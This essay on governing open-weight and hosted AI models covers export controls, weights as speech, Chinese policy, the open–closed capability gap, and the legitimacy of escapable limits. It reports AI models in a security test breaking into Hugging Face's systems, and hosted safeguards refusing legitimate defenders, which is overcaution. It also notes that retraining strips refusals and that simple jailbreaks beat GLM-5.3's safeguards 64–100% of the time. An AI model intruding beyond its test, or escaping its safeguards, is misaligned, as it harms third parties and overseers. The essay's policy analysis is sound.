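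Chip controls affect companies that want to train the next model. On November 19, 2026, the Commerce Department introduced a rule covering data centers that rent computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a license to provide advanced chips if it knows that a data center anywhere in the world will use them to give such companies more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also requires licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials feared that buyers there would pass them on.

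The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

That is small for a company training a leading model, but it is still a lot of computing power. OpenAI spent 2.1 million H100-hours training the larger gpt-oss model, and 760 chips could supply that in just under four months. Running a finished model takes far less. Kimi K3's 1.5-terabyte file would fit in the memory of about 20 H100s, and gpt-oss needs only one. A chip rule that slows Moonshot's next training run would therefore barely affect a criminal group with a copy of its last model.

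People also disagree about how well these controls slow training. Amodei believes that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points to more efficient methods, gaps in enforcement and a fast-growing gray market, and recommends several layers of control because people will get around any single one. Just Security takes a middle position, arguing that export controls can gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI.

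The government could reach users of an already public model more directly through cloud companies. Few people own 20 H100s, so most users of K3 need somebody else's computers. If the government made American companies liable for hosting K3, the large cloud providers would probably stop offering it, and thousands of customers would lose easy access. But it is much harder for a provider to see what a customer runs on rented chips than which models it offers through its own API. Liability would also not reach foreign cloud companies, anyone with enough hardware of their own, or models small enough to run on a laptop.

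Download sites matter most on the day a model is released. As an American company, Hugging Face would have to obey an order to remove a model, and businesses would then worry about where another copy came from. But the order would have the same gap as a recall under the EU AI Act. People could also still get copies from Chinese sites or file-sharing networks, much as Civitai's users moved banned models to another host.

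A rule for corporate users would be the easiest to enforce, because large companies keep records, employ lawyers and can be fined. They are also the users least likely to build a weapon with the model. A ban would still reduce risks to the companies themselves, such as hidden flaws in the model or official Chinese framing in its answers. Deciding which models counted as Chinese would be hard, though. Perplexity retrained R1 in San Francisco, and Rio de Janeiro's city government built its own model on Alibaba's Qwen.

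The measures that officials discussed in July would affect who can conveniently use a model, but they wouldn't set a bound on what the model may do. The government could also use cloud hosting to set one. Instead of banning K3, it could require any company that hosts the model to filter out requests for weapons instructions. Customers would keep a cheap model, and the limit would cover everyone who needed a host. Neither the ban nor the filtering rule would cover people who run the model themselves.

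### Whether weights count as speech

If the government restricted publication itself, it would face the First Amendment's protection of speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing scheme for them should include First Amendment protections regardless.

The closest precedents come from encryption. In the 1990s, American export rules on strong encryption software required Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, to get a license before publishing a program. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for Bernstein, reasoning that programmers use source code to explain ideas and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion, with no firm deadline and no adequate court review. The court then withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, but the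 government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a different appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but said the government may have good reasons to regulate what the code does.

Weights fit these cases awkwardly because nobody learns much by reading billions of numbers, whereas a programmer can read source code. The Bernstein panel also stressed that it was not declaring all software expressive. But researchers publish weights to share results, and others study them to learn how models work. A court could find weights partly expressive and still let the government restrict them because of what they can do.

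Restrictions on Chinese models may also conflict with Americans' limited right to receive speech from abroad. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which people had to ask the post office to deliver foreign "communist political propaganda". The post office had held back a copy of *Peking Review*, among other items. Sanctions law also generally doesn't let the president block "informational materials" from other countries, and in 2020 two federal judges relied on that limit when they stopped restrictions on TikTok. Whether either principle covers model weights is unsettled.

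If weights do count as speech, a licensing scheme would need safeguards like those in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state board that approved films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court required the board to decide quickly and, if it wanted to stop a film, to go to court and prove its case. For weights, the government would have to publish its criteria, decide by a short deadline, and, if it wanted to block a release, show a judge why that particular model is too dangerous. The June directive had few of these safeguards. It was sent to one company by letter, and the company got its models back by negotiating.

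Encryption is also commonly cited as a reason not to try to control AI models at all. *The Crypto Wars Are Back*, by the security company Corgea, notes that export controls on encryption handicapped American companies while determined adversaries got strong encryption anyway. More broadly, Sherman (2026) argues in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls on software and data have fared far worse than those on physical goods. But the mathematics of encryption was public, and a single student could write a working program, whereas only a few companies can afford to train a leading AI model. A government therefore has a much better chance of acting before the first copy of a model exists. After that, the comparison with encryption is fairly close.

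### China's controls at the source

The Chinese government can stop Chinese developers from releasing models, while Washington can only react once they are released. Beijing began discussing such restrictions before Kimi K3 appeared. In early July, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. CNAS (2026) notes that the options went as far as barring public release.

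On October 16, the ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to its export control list, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the proposal would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the export of 26. The 14 include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve defense or core government work.

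According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the Chinese draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreign access through APIs, websites and apps. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and would simplify licensing for new open-source exports. The United States did nearly the reverse in June, when it restricted access to hosted models but left open weights unregulated. If the worry is that a decision can't be undone, licensing new open-source exports makes more sense than restricting hosted access.

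The ministry said one purpose was to prevent misuse, including AI that can write and modify malicious software by itself. Another purpose is evidently to protect valuable technology from foreign competitors. Such a control could stop a release without reflecting any limit that people inside or outside China had chosen.

China has not blocked open releases so far. Exporters have had to register certain transfers since October 16, while the government prepares final rules. On October 22, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas (ChinaTechNews, *China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro two weeks later.

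Opinions differ on where Chinese policy is heading. CNAS's October paper, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, describes the draft as a sign that Beijing's longtime support for open-weight models may be shifting. In August, Webster (2026) had argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government wanted both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping encouraged open source and then called for AI to remain secure and controllable.

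China has practical reasons to keep publishing open weights. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes them as part of a national strategy and a hedge against American chip controls. Tiered rules that keep most models open but close the most dangerous ones would let the government keep most of that benefit. The draft's simplified licensing fits tiered rules better than a general retreat from openness.

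### US policy in December 2026

The United States has no general ban on publishing or using open-weight models, whether American or Chinese, and developers do not need a license to release them. The Commerce Department created an export classification for closed model weights in January 2025 but never enforced it, and the November chip rule also formally removed it. The department is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, 2027.

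The main federal check on new models is voluntary. Under a framework described by CEPA, AI companies give the authorities access to their most advanced models 30 days before release. For an open-weight model, those 30 days would be the government's last chance to ask for a change that every copy would include. An American company that publishes weights has some reason to cooperate after seeing what happened to Anthropic in June, but Moonshot has much less.

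Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, complained in late September that government policy on open weights had received surprisingly little attention, even as AI safety dominated political debate. Open models had not fallen further behind by then, though Withers had thought in 2024 that they might. UK AISI estimated in July that the leading ones were only four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority, so that people who download a model have a good American alternative to the Chinese ones. Such a model could have stronger limits built in, but people would have to choose to use it.

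## How much a bound achieves when some users can leave it

In each of the seven cases, some people stayed within the limit and others could get around it.

| Case | Who set the bound | Where it sat | Who could escape it | Cost of escaping | What it still achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec and gpt-oss | OpenAI, after surveying about 1,000 people | Training, plus monitoring and account controls on hosted models | Anyone running gpt-oss | Some retraining, or finding an altered copy | Enforceable rules in ChatGPT; default refusals in unaltered copies |
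| Llama's refusals and license | Meta | Weights and a contract | Anyone with the file | Ten training examples for many refusals; a small legal risk for breaking the license | Probably compliance by large companies |
| DeepSeek R1's political limits | The Chinese government | Law, server filters and weights | Users abroad, and private users in China | Little, once Perplexity had published its version | Control of public services in China; official framing in unaltered copies abroad |
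| Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability | Moonshot | Training data | Anyone able to run the model | Almost nothing, since most of the ability remained | A drop from 90.5% to 81.0% on Moonshot's test |
| Sexual images of children and non-consenting adults | Legislatures in the UK, the US and the EU | Criminal law, and duties on suppliers and platforms | People who make images privately and never share them | A risk of prison in some countries | Arrests, removal of published images, pressure on hosts |
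| EU rules for general-purpose models | The European Parliament and national governments | Duties on developers | People with saved copies, and most people who modify models | Very little computing power | Risk assessment before release; power over official distribution |
| US withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The Commerce Department | Access to hosted models | Users who switched to open models | A weaker model | An 18-day shutdown and extra safeguards |

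How hard a bound was to escape depended mostly on where it was applied, and very little on who had chosen it. Retraining removed a government's rules from R1 much as it removed a company's rules from Llama 2. Criminal law is different because someone with a private copy still risks prison, however easily they can change the model.

Besides getting past the limit, someone who leaves a hosted model may have to accept a weaker one, and must either run it themselves or find a company that will. A bound's effect depends on how many people find that worthwhile and how well they do afterwards.

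### The gap between open and closed models

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked for the first publicly available closed model to score at least as high as Kimi K3.1 Pro on an index of general ability. Claude Fable 5.1 had done so 93 days earlier. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, but it grows daily until somebody releases a better open model, so release-day figures make open models look closer than they usually are. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

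Other measures give similar results. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimates about 4.4 months based on the length of tasks that models can complete. The lag used to be less predictable. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

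These figures may make open models look more capable than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions. One possible reason is that some developers train on published questions, deliberately or not.

Hacking is the dangerous ability with the most detailed evidence. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months before. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it got about as far as a model nearly seven months older, though UK AISI considered this weaker evidence because it had fewer such tests. For open models released between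 January and September 2025, UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of a closed model from February 2026, but found its overall ability closer to that of a closed model from December 2025.

The gap in hacking ability between open and closed models may have stopped shrinking. Two closed models improved sharply in April, and UK AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would make similar jumps. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind. Barry identifies that model as GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch and UK AISI used different indexes, so we can't conclude from their estimates that the gap widened.

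A lag of a few months matters only for uses that need the newest abilities. John's neighbor, who wants a manipulative letter about the mayor, would lose almost nothing by switching, because models could write such letters years ago. An attacker trying to break into a well-defended network would lose much more.

### How many people use open models

OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes developers' requests to models from many companies. In August 2026, eight of its ten most-used models were open-weight, and seven of those were Chinese, according to Mozilla. That month DeepSeek overtook Google, which had led in number of requests for 51 weeks.

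OpenRouter's rankings leave out people who use ChatGPT or another company's app, customers who buy access directly from a model's developer, and anyone who runs a model at home. The software developers who use OpenRouter may not be typical either, since its main attraction is easy switching between models.

Estimates of open models' share also depend on the unit of measurement. A program that works through a large body of code can use more tokens in an afternoon than a person chatting uses in a year, and whoever pays for it has a strong reason to choose a cheap model. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites the first edition of Mozilla's report, in which open models accounted for 20% of tokens used but only 4% of revenue.

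These figures don't measure how many people are escaping a bound. Many developers choose open models for their price. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* reports that developers are increasingly replacing expensive models with cheaper open ones for easier tasks. OpenRouter's traffic also goes to models hosted by companies that can still filter requests.

Switching between models is already routine for developers. In the survey behind Mozilla's report, 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. When one model refuses a request, a developer may already have another set up, unlike most people who use a chatbot app.

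### Running a large model, or paying someone else to

Running one of the largest models privately is still difficult. Kimi K3 needs about 20 high-end chips just to hold its weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written by the Chinese organization Concordia AI with Z.ai, argues that the risk is concentrated among well-resourced groups because running and retraining such models takes computing power and expertise. But it also points out that one altered copy can reach many users. Those users still need the chips to run it but don't have to retrain it themselves.

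Smaller models need less equipment but are less capable. In September, the best open model trailed the closed leader by three points on the general index that Mozilla used. The best model that fits on one server was ten points behind the leader, and the best for a single graphics chip was 23 points behind. Someone who wants complete privacy on cheap hardware therefore gives up much more capability than the usual lag between open and closed models suggests.

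Developers' complaints also suggest that the effort of running open models keeps many of them on closed ones. In Mozilla's survey, 27% named high computing costs as a challenge with open models and 23% named difficult deployment, while 17% said the models didn't perform well enough.

Hosting companies remove much of this difficulty by running open models for customers, who then need no chips of their own. The price can be very low. UK AISI calculated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with a closed Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

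But they would have to send every request to a host, so a rule requiring hosts to filter would still cover them if the host's country enforced it. Without such a rule, a host that competes on price may have little reason to add filters.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a security test intruded into Hugging Face's internal systems, as OpenAI (2026) later acknowledged. The investigation that followed gives an unusually clear example of displacement, in which users move from a service with a limit to one without it.

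Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff tried to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first used leading commercial models through APIs, which meant submitting large amounts of real attack code. The providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) also reports the blocked requests.

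Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, which kept the attack data and stolen credentials in-house. The analysis took hours, when it would usually take days. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready before an incident.

The bound had driven away people doing the work that a rule against hacking is supposed to encourage. Hugging Face could leave easily because it had the hardware and staff. A small hospital under attack might have had neither and would have been stuck with the refusals, so the safeguards could do the most harm to defenders who can't leave.

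Hugging Face said that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Providers can reduce this kind of displacement by checking who their customers are and giving approved defenders more access. The Cambridge researcher Hanna Foerster says in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall) that some providers already do this for defensive security, but that academics who study attacks find such access much harder to get.

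### A simple model of displacement

A small calculation can combine how many people leave with how capable the open model is. All its numbers are invented.

Suppose 100 attempts at a forbidden use would succeed on a hosted model with no bound. The company adds a bound that stops all of them. A share *s* of the users then moves to an open model, where they succeed at a rate *r* relative to the hosted one. The number of successes left is:

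100 × *s* × *r*

Determined attackers will usually switch to an open model, but it may lack abilities they need. With *s* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.5, 45 successes remain. Most casual users give up instead of switching, even though an open model could do what they want nearly as well. With *s* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.9, only 9 successes remain.

The bound prevents more than half of the successes even among determined attackers, but mainly because the open model is worse, so the protection weakens as open models improve. Kimi K3 scored 32% on the exploit-writing test ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged about 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In August, Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3, against 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 (eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). The ratio of the open model's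 score to the American score was about 0.42 in the first comparison and about 0.70 in the second.

If *r* rose in the same way and *s* stayed at 0.9, the number of successes left would rise from 38 to 63. The benchmark gives credit for partial progress, so its scores are only a rough guide to how often a real attack would work. No comparable measurement of *s* exists. The calculation also assumes that the hosted bound never fails. Some jailbreaks work, so it overstates what the bound achieves.

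Counting successes makes sense for harms such as fraud, where 45 cases are clearly better than 100. It is less useful when one success would be a disaster. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of causing the disaster, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts does so is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose *p*, the chance that a single attempt causes a catastrophe, is 0.001, and a bound cuts the number of attempts from 1,000 to 100. The risk of catastrophe falls from 63% to about 10%. That is a large improvement, but few people who voted to ban help with nerve agents would be satisfied with it.

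The improvement may also be temporary. At 100 attempts a year, there will have been 1,000 after ten years, and the total risk will be back at 63%. If better open models raise *p* to 0.01, 100 attempts are enough to produce the same risk.

### What partial coverage can still achieve

When some users can leave a bound, it works best if it protects the person using the model. Suppose the public decides that chatbots must not encourage self-harm or flatter people into false beliefs. A company that follows the rule protects everyone who stays with its app, no matter how many others download a different model. Most of these users don't want to escape the rule, and many would never think of changing models.

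When a bound protects other people, each user who leaves takes away some of that protection. The bound can still prevent much of the common, low-effort harm. Many teenagers may make a sexual fake of a classmate if it takes one click in a popular app, but fewer will if it takes a download, a powerful computer and an evening of reading instructions. The rule doesn't protect the victims of those who persist.

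A bound can also give defenders time before a capability spreads. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated exploits on its own, only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months later, Anthropic judged that GLM-5.3 had made similarly strong abilities available to anyone. In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

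Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the restriction itself, so it has an interest in describing the delay as useful. Its comparison may also overstate how far GLM-5.3 had caught up. The security company Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but it was behind those of the leading closed models.

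Finding a flaw also doesn't protect anyone until a fix reaches users. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks from published Firefox fixes that users had not yet received, for roughly $1,000 per attack. The months gained help most when organizations can install fixes quickly. They would help much less against a new virus, since vaccines take longer than software fixes.

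Partial coverage can't guarantee that something never happens. It fails most clearly when users are determined, the open model is good enough, and they can act in private. A political campaign that wants tailored messages meets all three conditions, since it has a motive, doesn't need the latest model, and has the money for its own server. Voters can therefore still receive such messages even if OpenAI's rule keeps ChatGPT from writing them.

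### Whether restriction can reduce safety

Gomes argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting access can backfire if there is no supervised alternative that meets people's needs. They may turn instead to foreign providers, smuggled chips or models on private machines, where nobody can monitor them.

Gomes offers two pieces of evidence for this. US authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips, and in a Gartner survey of cybersecurity leaders, 69% of organizations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Both findings show that people evade restrictions, but neither shows that the restrictions increased harm. The smuggling figure doesn't measure how many chips the controls kept out, and the companies that provide public AI tools can often still monitor how employees use them.

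The Hugging Face incident supports Gomes better. A blanket refusal moved legitimate work to a model with no outside supervision and slowed the defenders.

The displacement model shows when the same thing could happen with attackers. In the model's simplest form, a bound can't increase the number of successes, because *s* and *r* are at most 1. But instead of refusing everyone or allowing everything, a company may be able to accept risky requests from customers whose identity it has checked, and monitor what they do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this supervision would stop 60 of the 100 attempts and the other 40 would succeed. Refusing everyone would leave 45 successes among the determined attackers, slightly more than under supervision, but only 9 among the casual users, which is far fewer.

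Refusal therefore backfires when *s* × *r* is larger than the share of attempts that supervision would miss. This is most plausible for work like malware analysis, which has many legitimate users and good open alternatives, and much less plausible for nerve agent instructions, which hardly any member of the public needs.

Even if American developers keep their weights private, users may be able to get comparable models elsewhere. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley quoted by Hall, doubts that restricting American developers would stop malicious people from doing so. Hedlin argues that an American ban on open-weight models would reduce safety by leaving the field to Chinese developers, whose models would keep spreading. Both arguments are strong when a comparable model is already public, but weaker when none is, because keeping the weights private then leaves users with no equally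 capable model to switch to.

How long that advantage lasts depends on other developers. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Restraint by one company or country therefore works only until the least cautious capable competitor catches up, which currently takes months.

Gomes would rather put controls into the chips, for example by having them record training runs and limit large jobs that nobody has verified. This could reach people who run models privately, but only once they use the new chips. Limits on large jobs would also do little to stop people from removing a model's refusals, because that takes so little computing power.

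## What legitimacy a bound can claim when some can escape it

A bound on AI can still deserve obedience or respect when some people escape it, just as a speed limit still applies when some drivers break it. Critics need a further argument, such as that the bound is futile, that it is unfair to the people who comply, or that the wrong people chose it. Defenders can reply that a bound is easier to accept when people are free to leave it, and that a public standard has value even where nobody can enforce it.

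### Futility

According to the futility argument, a rule has authority only if somebody can enforce it. Nobody can enforce a bound on a model running on a stranger's laptop, so the bound would have no authority there, and a public vote for it would have been partly meaningless.

Two influential legal philosophers of the twentieth century rejected that premise, at least for single rules. Hans Kelsen, in *General Theory of Law and State* (1945), gave the example of a thief who escapes. The judge can't punish him, but the law still forbade the theft. Kelsen also argued that power alone doesn't make a command binding. A bandit can force people to hand over their cash, but they have no duty to do so. In Kelsen's view, a command is binding if a higher rule authorizes someone to issue it, as a constitution authorizes a parliament.

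Kelsen thought a legal system as a whole must be broadly effective. If people stop following it, as after a successful revolution, all its rules lose their validity, and any that seem to survive are valid only because the new regime has adopted them. A single rule can be ineffective without invalidating the whole system, though Kelsen thought the rule would eventually lapse if it stayed ineffective.

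H. L. A. Hart took a similar view in *The Foundations of a Legal System*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), but he thought disuse ends a rule only if the legal system provides for this. He compared applying a system that everyone disregards to scoring a game by a rule the players never accepted.

A legal system can also function among only some of the people it claims to govern. In *The Efficacy Condition*, Adams discusses Yap, in Micronesia, when it was under American trusteeship. Yap had a legislature, a few judges and a legal code copied from the United States, but few residents knew what the code contained, and they settled many of their problems by traditional means. The legal theorist Brian Tamanaha concluded that a legal system can exist without general obedience. Adams thinks the system existed but controlled mainly the business of government and much of life in the capital,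 which was less than it claimed to control.

Whether a bound on AI resembles a single law that people often break or a whole system that has no effect depends on who made it. The EU's ban on systems that generate sexual images of children belongs to a working legal system, so a company that evades it is like a speeding driver. OpenAI's Model Spec has no such system behind it. Within ChatGPT, it is more like the rules of a club, which Adams distinguishes from law because clubs are voluntary and govern only their members. On the laptop of John's neighbor, who wants the manipulative letter about the mayor, the Spec resembles Hart's unaccepted scoring rule, because no official applies it and nobody has agreed that OpenAI's word is final.

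Kelsen pointed out that legal rules are valid for particular places and people. Perplexity removed R1's political limits in San Francisco, where China's content rules don't apply, so its action is no evidence that those rules lack authority inside China.

It is also hard to tell how effective a rule is. Ramsauer (2025), in *The Efficacy Problem*, separates doing what the law requires for any reason, doing it with knowledge of the law, and doing it because the law requires it. Most people who never kill anyone belong in the first group, since killing doesn't occur to them. In studies from the United States, Britain and Australia, people often answered questions about the law little better than chance. Ramsauer tentatively suggests that a legal system exists only if most areas of law that matter in everyday life are more effective than not.

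Most chatbot users will never ask for help with a nerve agent, and many don't know that a rule forbids it, so their behavior is poor evidence that the rule works. Nor do the thousands of altered models on Hugging Face show that it has collapsed. Any rule has to leave some possibility of escape. Kelsen thought that a legal order people could never violate would be pointless, because it would only tell them to do what they do anyway.

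### Whether a user has reason to comply

None of this shows that anyone morally ought to comply. Kelsen thought that law could have any content, however bad, and Hart treated the moral duty to support a legal system as a separate question. The philosopher Joseph Raz was mainly concerned with that question, which he describes in *The Problem of Authority* (2006) as the problem of what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's.

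Joseph Raz's service conception of authority, developed in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), holds that an authority is legitimate for a person if they would probably act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgment. In later work he stressed that the matter must also be one on which acting well is more important than deciding for oneself.

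On this view, a bound can have authority over one user and not another. Most people have strong reasons not to contribute to a massacre but are poor judges of which chemical details are dangerous, so they do better by following a rule to avoid the subject. Those reasons still apply after someone else removes a model's refusals.

Raz thought that an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to a government's authority on drug safety. Hugging Face's investigators were in a similar position when hosted models refused their requests. A general rule against handling attack code would have made them worse at work they had good reason to do.

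Futility is a stronger objection to rules that help only if other people follow them too. A driver has reason to keep to the right mainly because everyone else does. Raz accepted that political authorities usually need real power to coordinate people. If most of the relevant people ignore a bound meant to coordinate behavior, the others may have little reason to follow it.

Raz's test also gives no special weight to the fact that the public made a decision. In *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, Rondel (2012) argues that the service conception cannot convincingly explain the source of democratic authority. In *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, Scott Hershovitz argues that Raz's test doesn't capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. A citizens' panel might choose a slightly worse rule than experts would have, and many people would still think the panel's rule deserved more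 respect. If they are right, a bound's legitimacy depends more on who took part in choosing it, and on what terms, than on how easily people can escape it.

### Unfairness to those who comply

Even a bound that does some good may treat people unequally. Users of a hosted model accept a restriction, while people who run their own copy avoid it and may still be safer because others comply. This leads to the objection that nobody owes restraint under an arrangement that lets others avoid their share.

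This objection draws on the principle of fair play. Simmons (1979), in *The Principle of Fair Play*, traces its first concise statement to Hart's 1955 essay *Are There Any Natural Rights?* Hart argued that when people limit their own freedom under the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit.

The political philosopher John Rawls added conditions in *Legal Obligation and the Duty of Fair Play* (1964). The arrangement must be just, benefit everyone, and depend on the cooperation of nearly everyone, and cooperating must require some sacrifice from each of them. It must also be possible to enjoy the benefits without contributing. When these conditions hold, anyone who has accepted the benefits has a duty to do their part.

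Applied to AI, the principle counts first against anyone who evades the limits. Simmons imagines a town that bans evening lawn watering to keep up the water pressure, although the pressure would hold even if half the residents ignored the ban. He thinks a resident who waters anyway wrongs the neighbors who don't. People who run an altered model often argue that their own use makes no difference because the file is already public. That may be true, but on Simmons's view it wouldn't make their conduct fair.

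The duty of fair play may not bind the person who leaves if that person never accepted a benefit. Rawls required acceptance, while Hart required only that a person benefit. Simmons imagines a mad doctor who kidnaps him and injects him with a drug that makes him stronger and more intelligent, so that he benefits without having accepted anything. People likewise benefit from a world with fewer chemical attacks whether they want to or not. Under Simmons's loosest test, a person accepts a benefit by not actively trying to avoid it. That would cover nearly everyone, but it is doubtful that so little can create a duty. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls stopped relying on fair play to explain why citizens should obey the law.

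The principle creates clearer duties for those who have chosen to take part. A company that signs the EU's Code of Practice and then gains customers or goodwill because other signatories behave well has accepted a benefit, unlike a hobbyist who has never heard of the Code.

The people who comply may still have a complaint, because it can be reasonable to refuse to cooperate without some assurance that others will. Suppose two rival campaigns each prefer an election without AI-written messages tailored to individual voters. All the numbers in this example are invented. If both hold back, each gets a result worth 4. If both use the messages, each gets 2. If only one uses them, it gets 3 and its rival gets 0. Let *q* be the chance that the rival holds back. The expected results are:

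Holding back: 4*q*

Using tailored messages: 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + *q*

Holding back is better only if 4*q* is greater than 2 + *q*, so *q* must be above two thirds. A campaign that would gladly hold back needs to be fairly confident that its rival will too. OpenAI's rule might give it that confidence if every campaign depended on ChatGPT. Open-weight models reduce that confidence because the rival can use them to write the messages in private.

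If being the only campaign to use the messages were worth 5 instead of 3, a campaign would do better by using them no matter how likely its rival was to hold back. Assurance that the rival would hold back would no longer be enough, and only a penalty or another change in incentives would help. Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* that even people willing to do their part may need a state to enforce the rules so that they can trust one another.

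The complaint about fairness is therefore strongest where compliance puts someone at a disadvantage against rivals or attackers. It has little force against a ban on helping with nerve agents, because hardly anyone loses anything by complying, and a person's duty not to help poison others doesn't depend on whether somebody else does.

The campaigns' complaint supports a wider rule more than it supports no rule. An election law could restrict tailored messages whichever model wrote them, although officials would still have trouble detecting breaches. The security teams' complaint supports an exemption. Simmons finds it plausible that a person's share of the burdens should match their share of the benefits. A hospital that a safeguard leaves more exposed to attackers has received less than its share of the benefits.

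### Who had a say

In 2023, OpenAI proposed giving influence over the rules to people who "use or are affected by" systems like ChatGPT. Those are two different groups. John may never have opened ChatGPT, but he could be affected by such a system because his neighbor wants to use one to manipulate him.

According to the scope objection, a decision has authority only over people who had a say in it, or at least a fair claim to a say that somebody respected. Models and the harms and benefits of using them cross borders, but company surveys and national elections include only some of the people affected.

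In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin examines who should have a vote. A group can't settle this democratically without first deciding who may vote on it. The usual answer is to include everyone whose interests the decision affects. But who is affected depends on which option wins, and that depends on who votes. To avoid this circularity, Goodin argues, the group would have to include anyone whom any possible decision might affect, which in practice means almost everyone in the world on almost every question. Since a world electorate is unlikely, he considers substitutes, such as limiting what a group may do to outsiders or compensating those it harms.

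Arash Abizadeh uses a narrower test in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008). He argues that a state must justify its use and threats of force to everyone subject to them, through institutions in which they can participate. He concludes that citizens have no right to set border controls alone, because those controls coerce foreigners as well. David Miller replied in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010) that keeping someone out of one country only prevents them from doing one thing, whereas coercion means forcing a person into a particular course of action.

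The two tests lead to different conclusions about OpenAI's survey. It falls far short of Goodin's standard because it covered only about 1,000 people who could read English, while the rules might affect many more. But ChatGPT doesn't coerce a user by refusing to write a letter, because the user can write it unaided or try another company. By Abizadeh's standard, OpenAI needs much less public authorization to limit its own service than a government needs to send people to prison. That difference would shrink if a few services became so important that people couldn't realistically do without them. The survey could be a reasonable source of advice about ChatGPT and still give OpenAI no authority over people who run gpt-oss.

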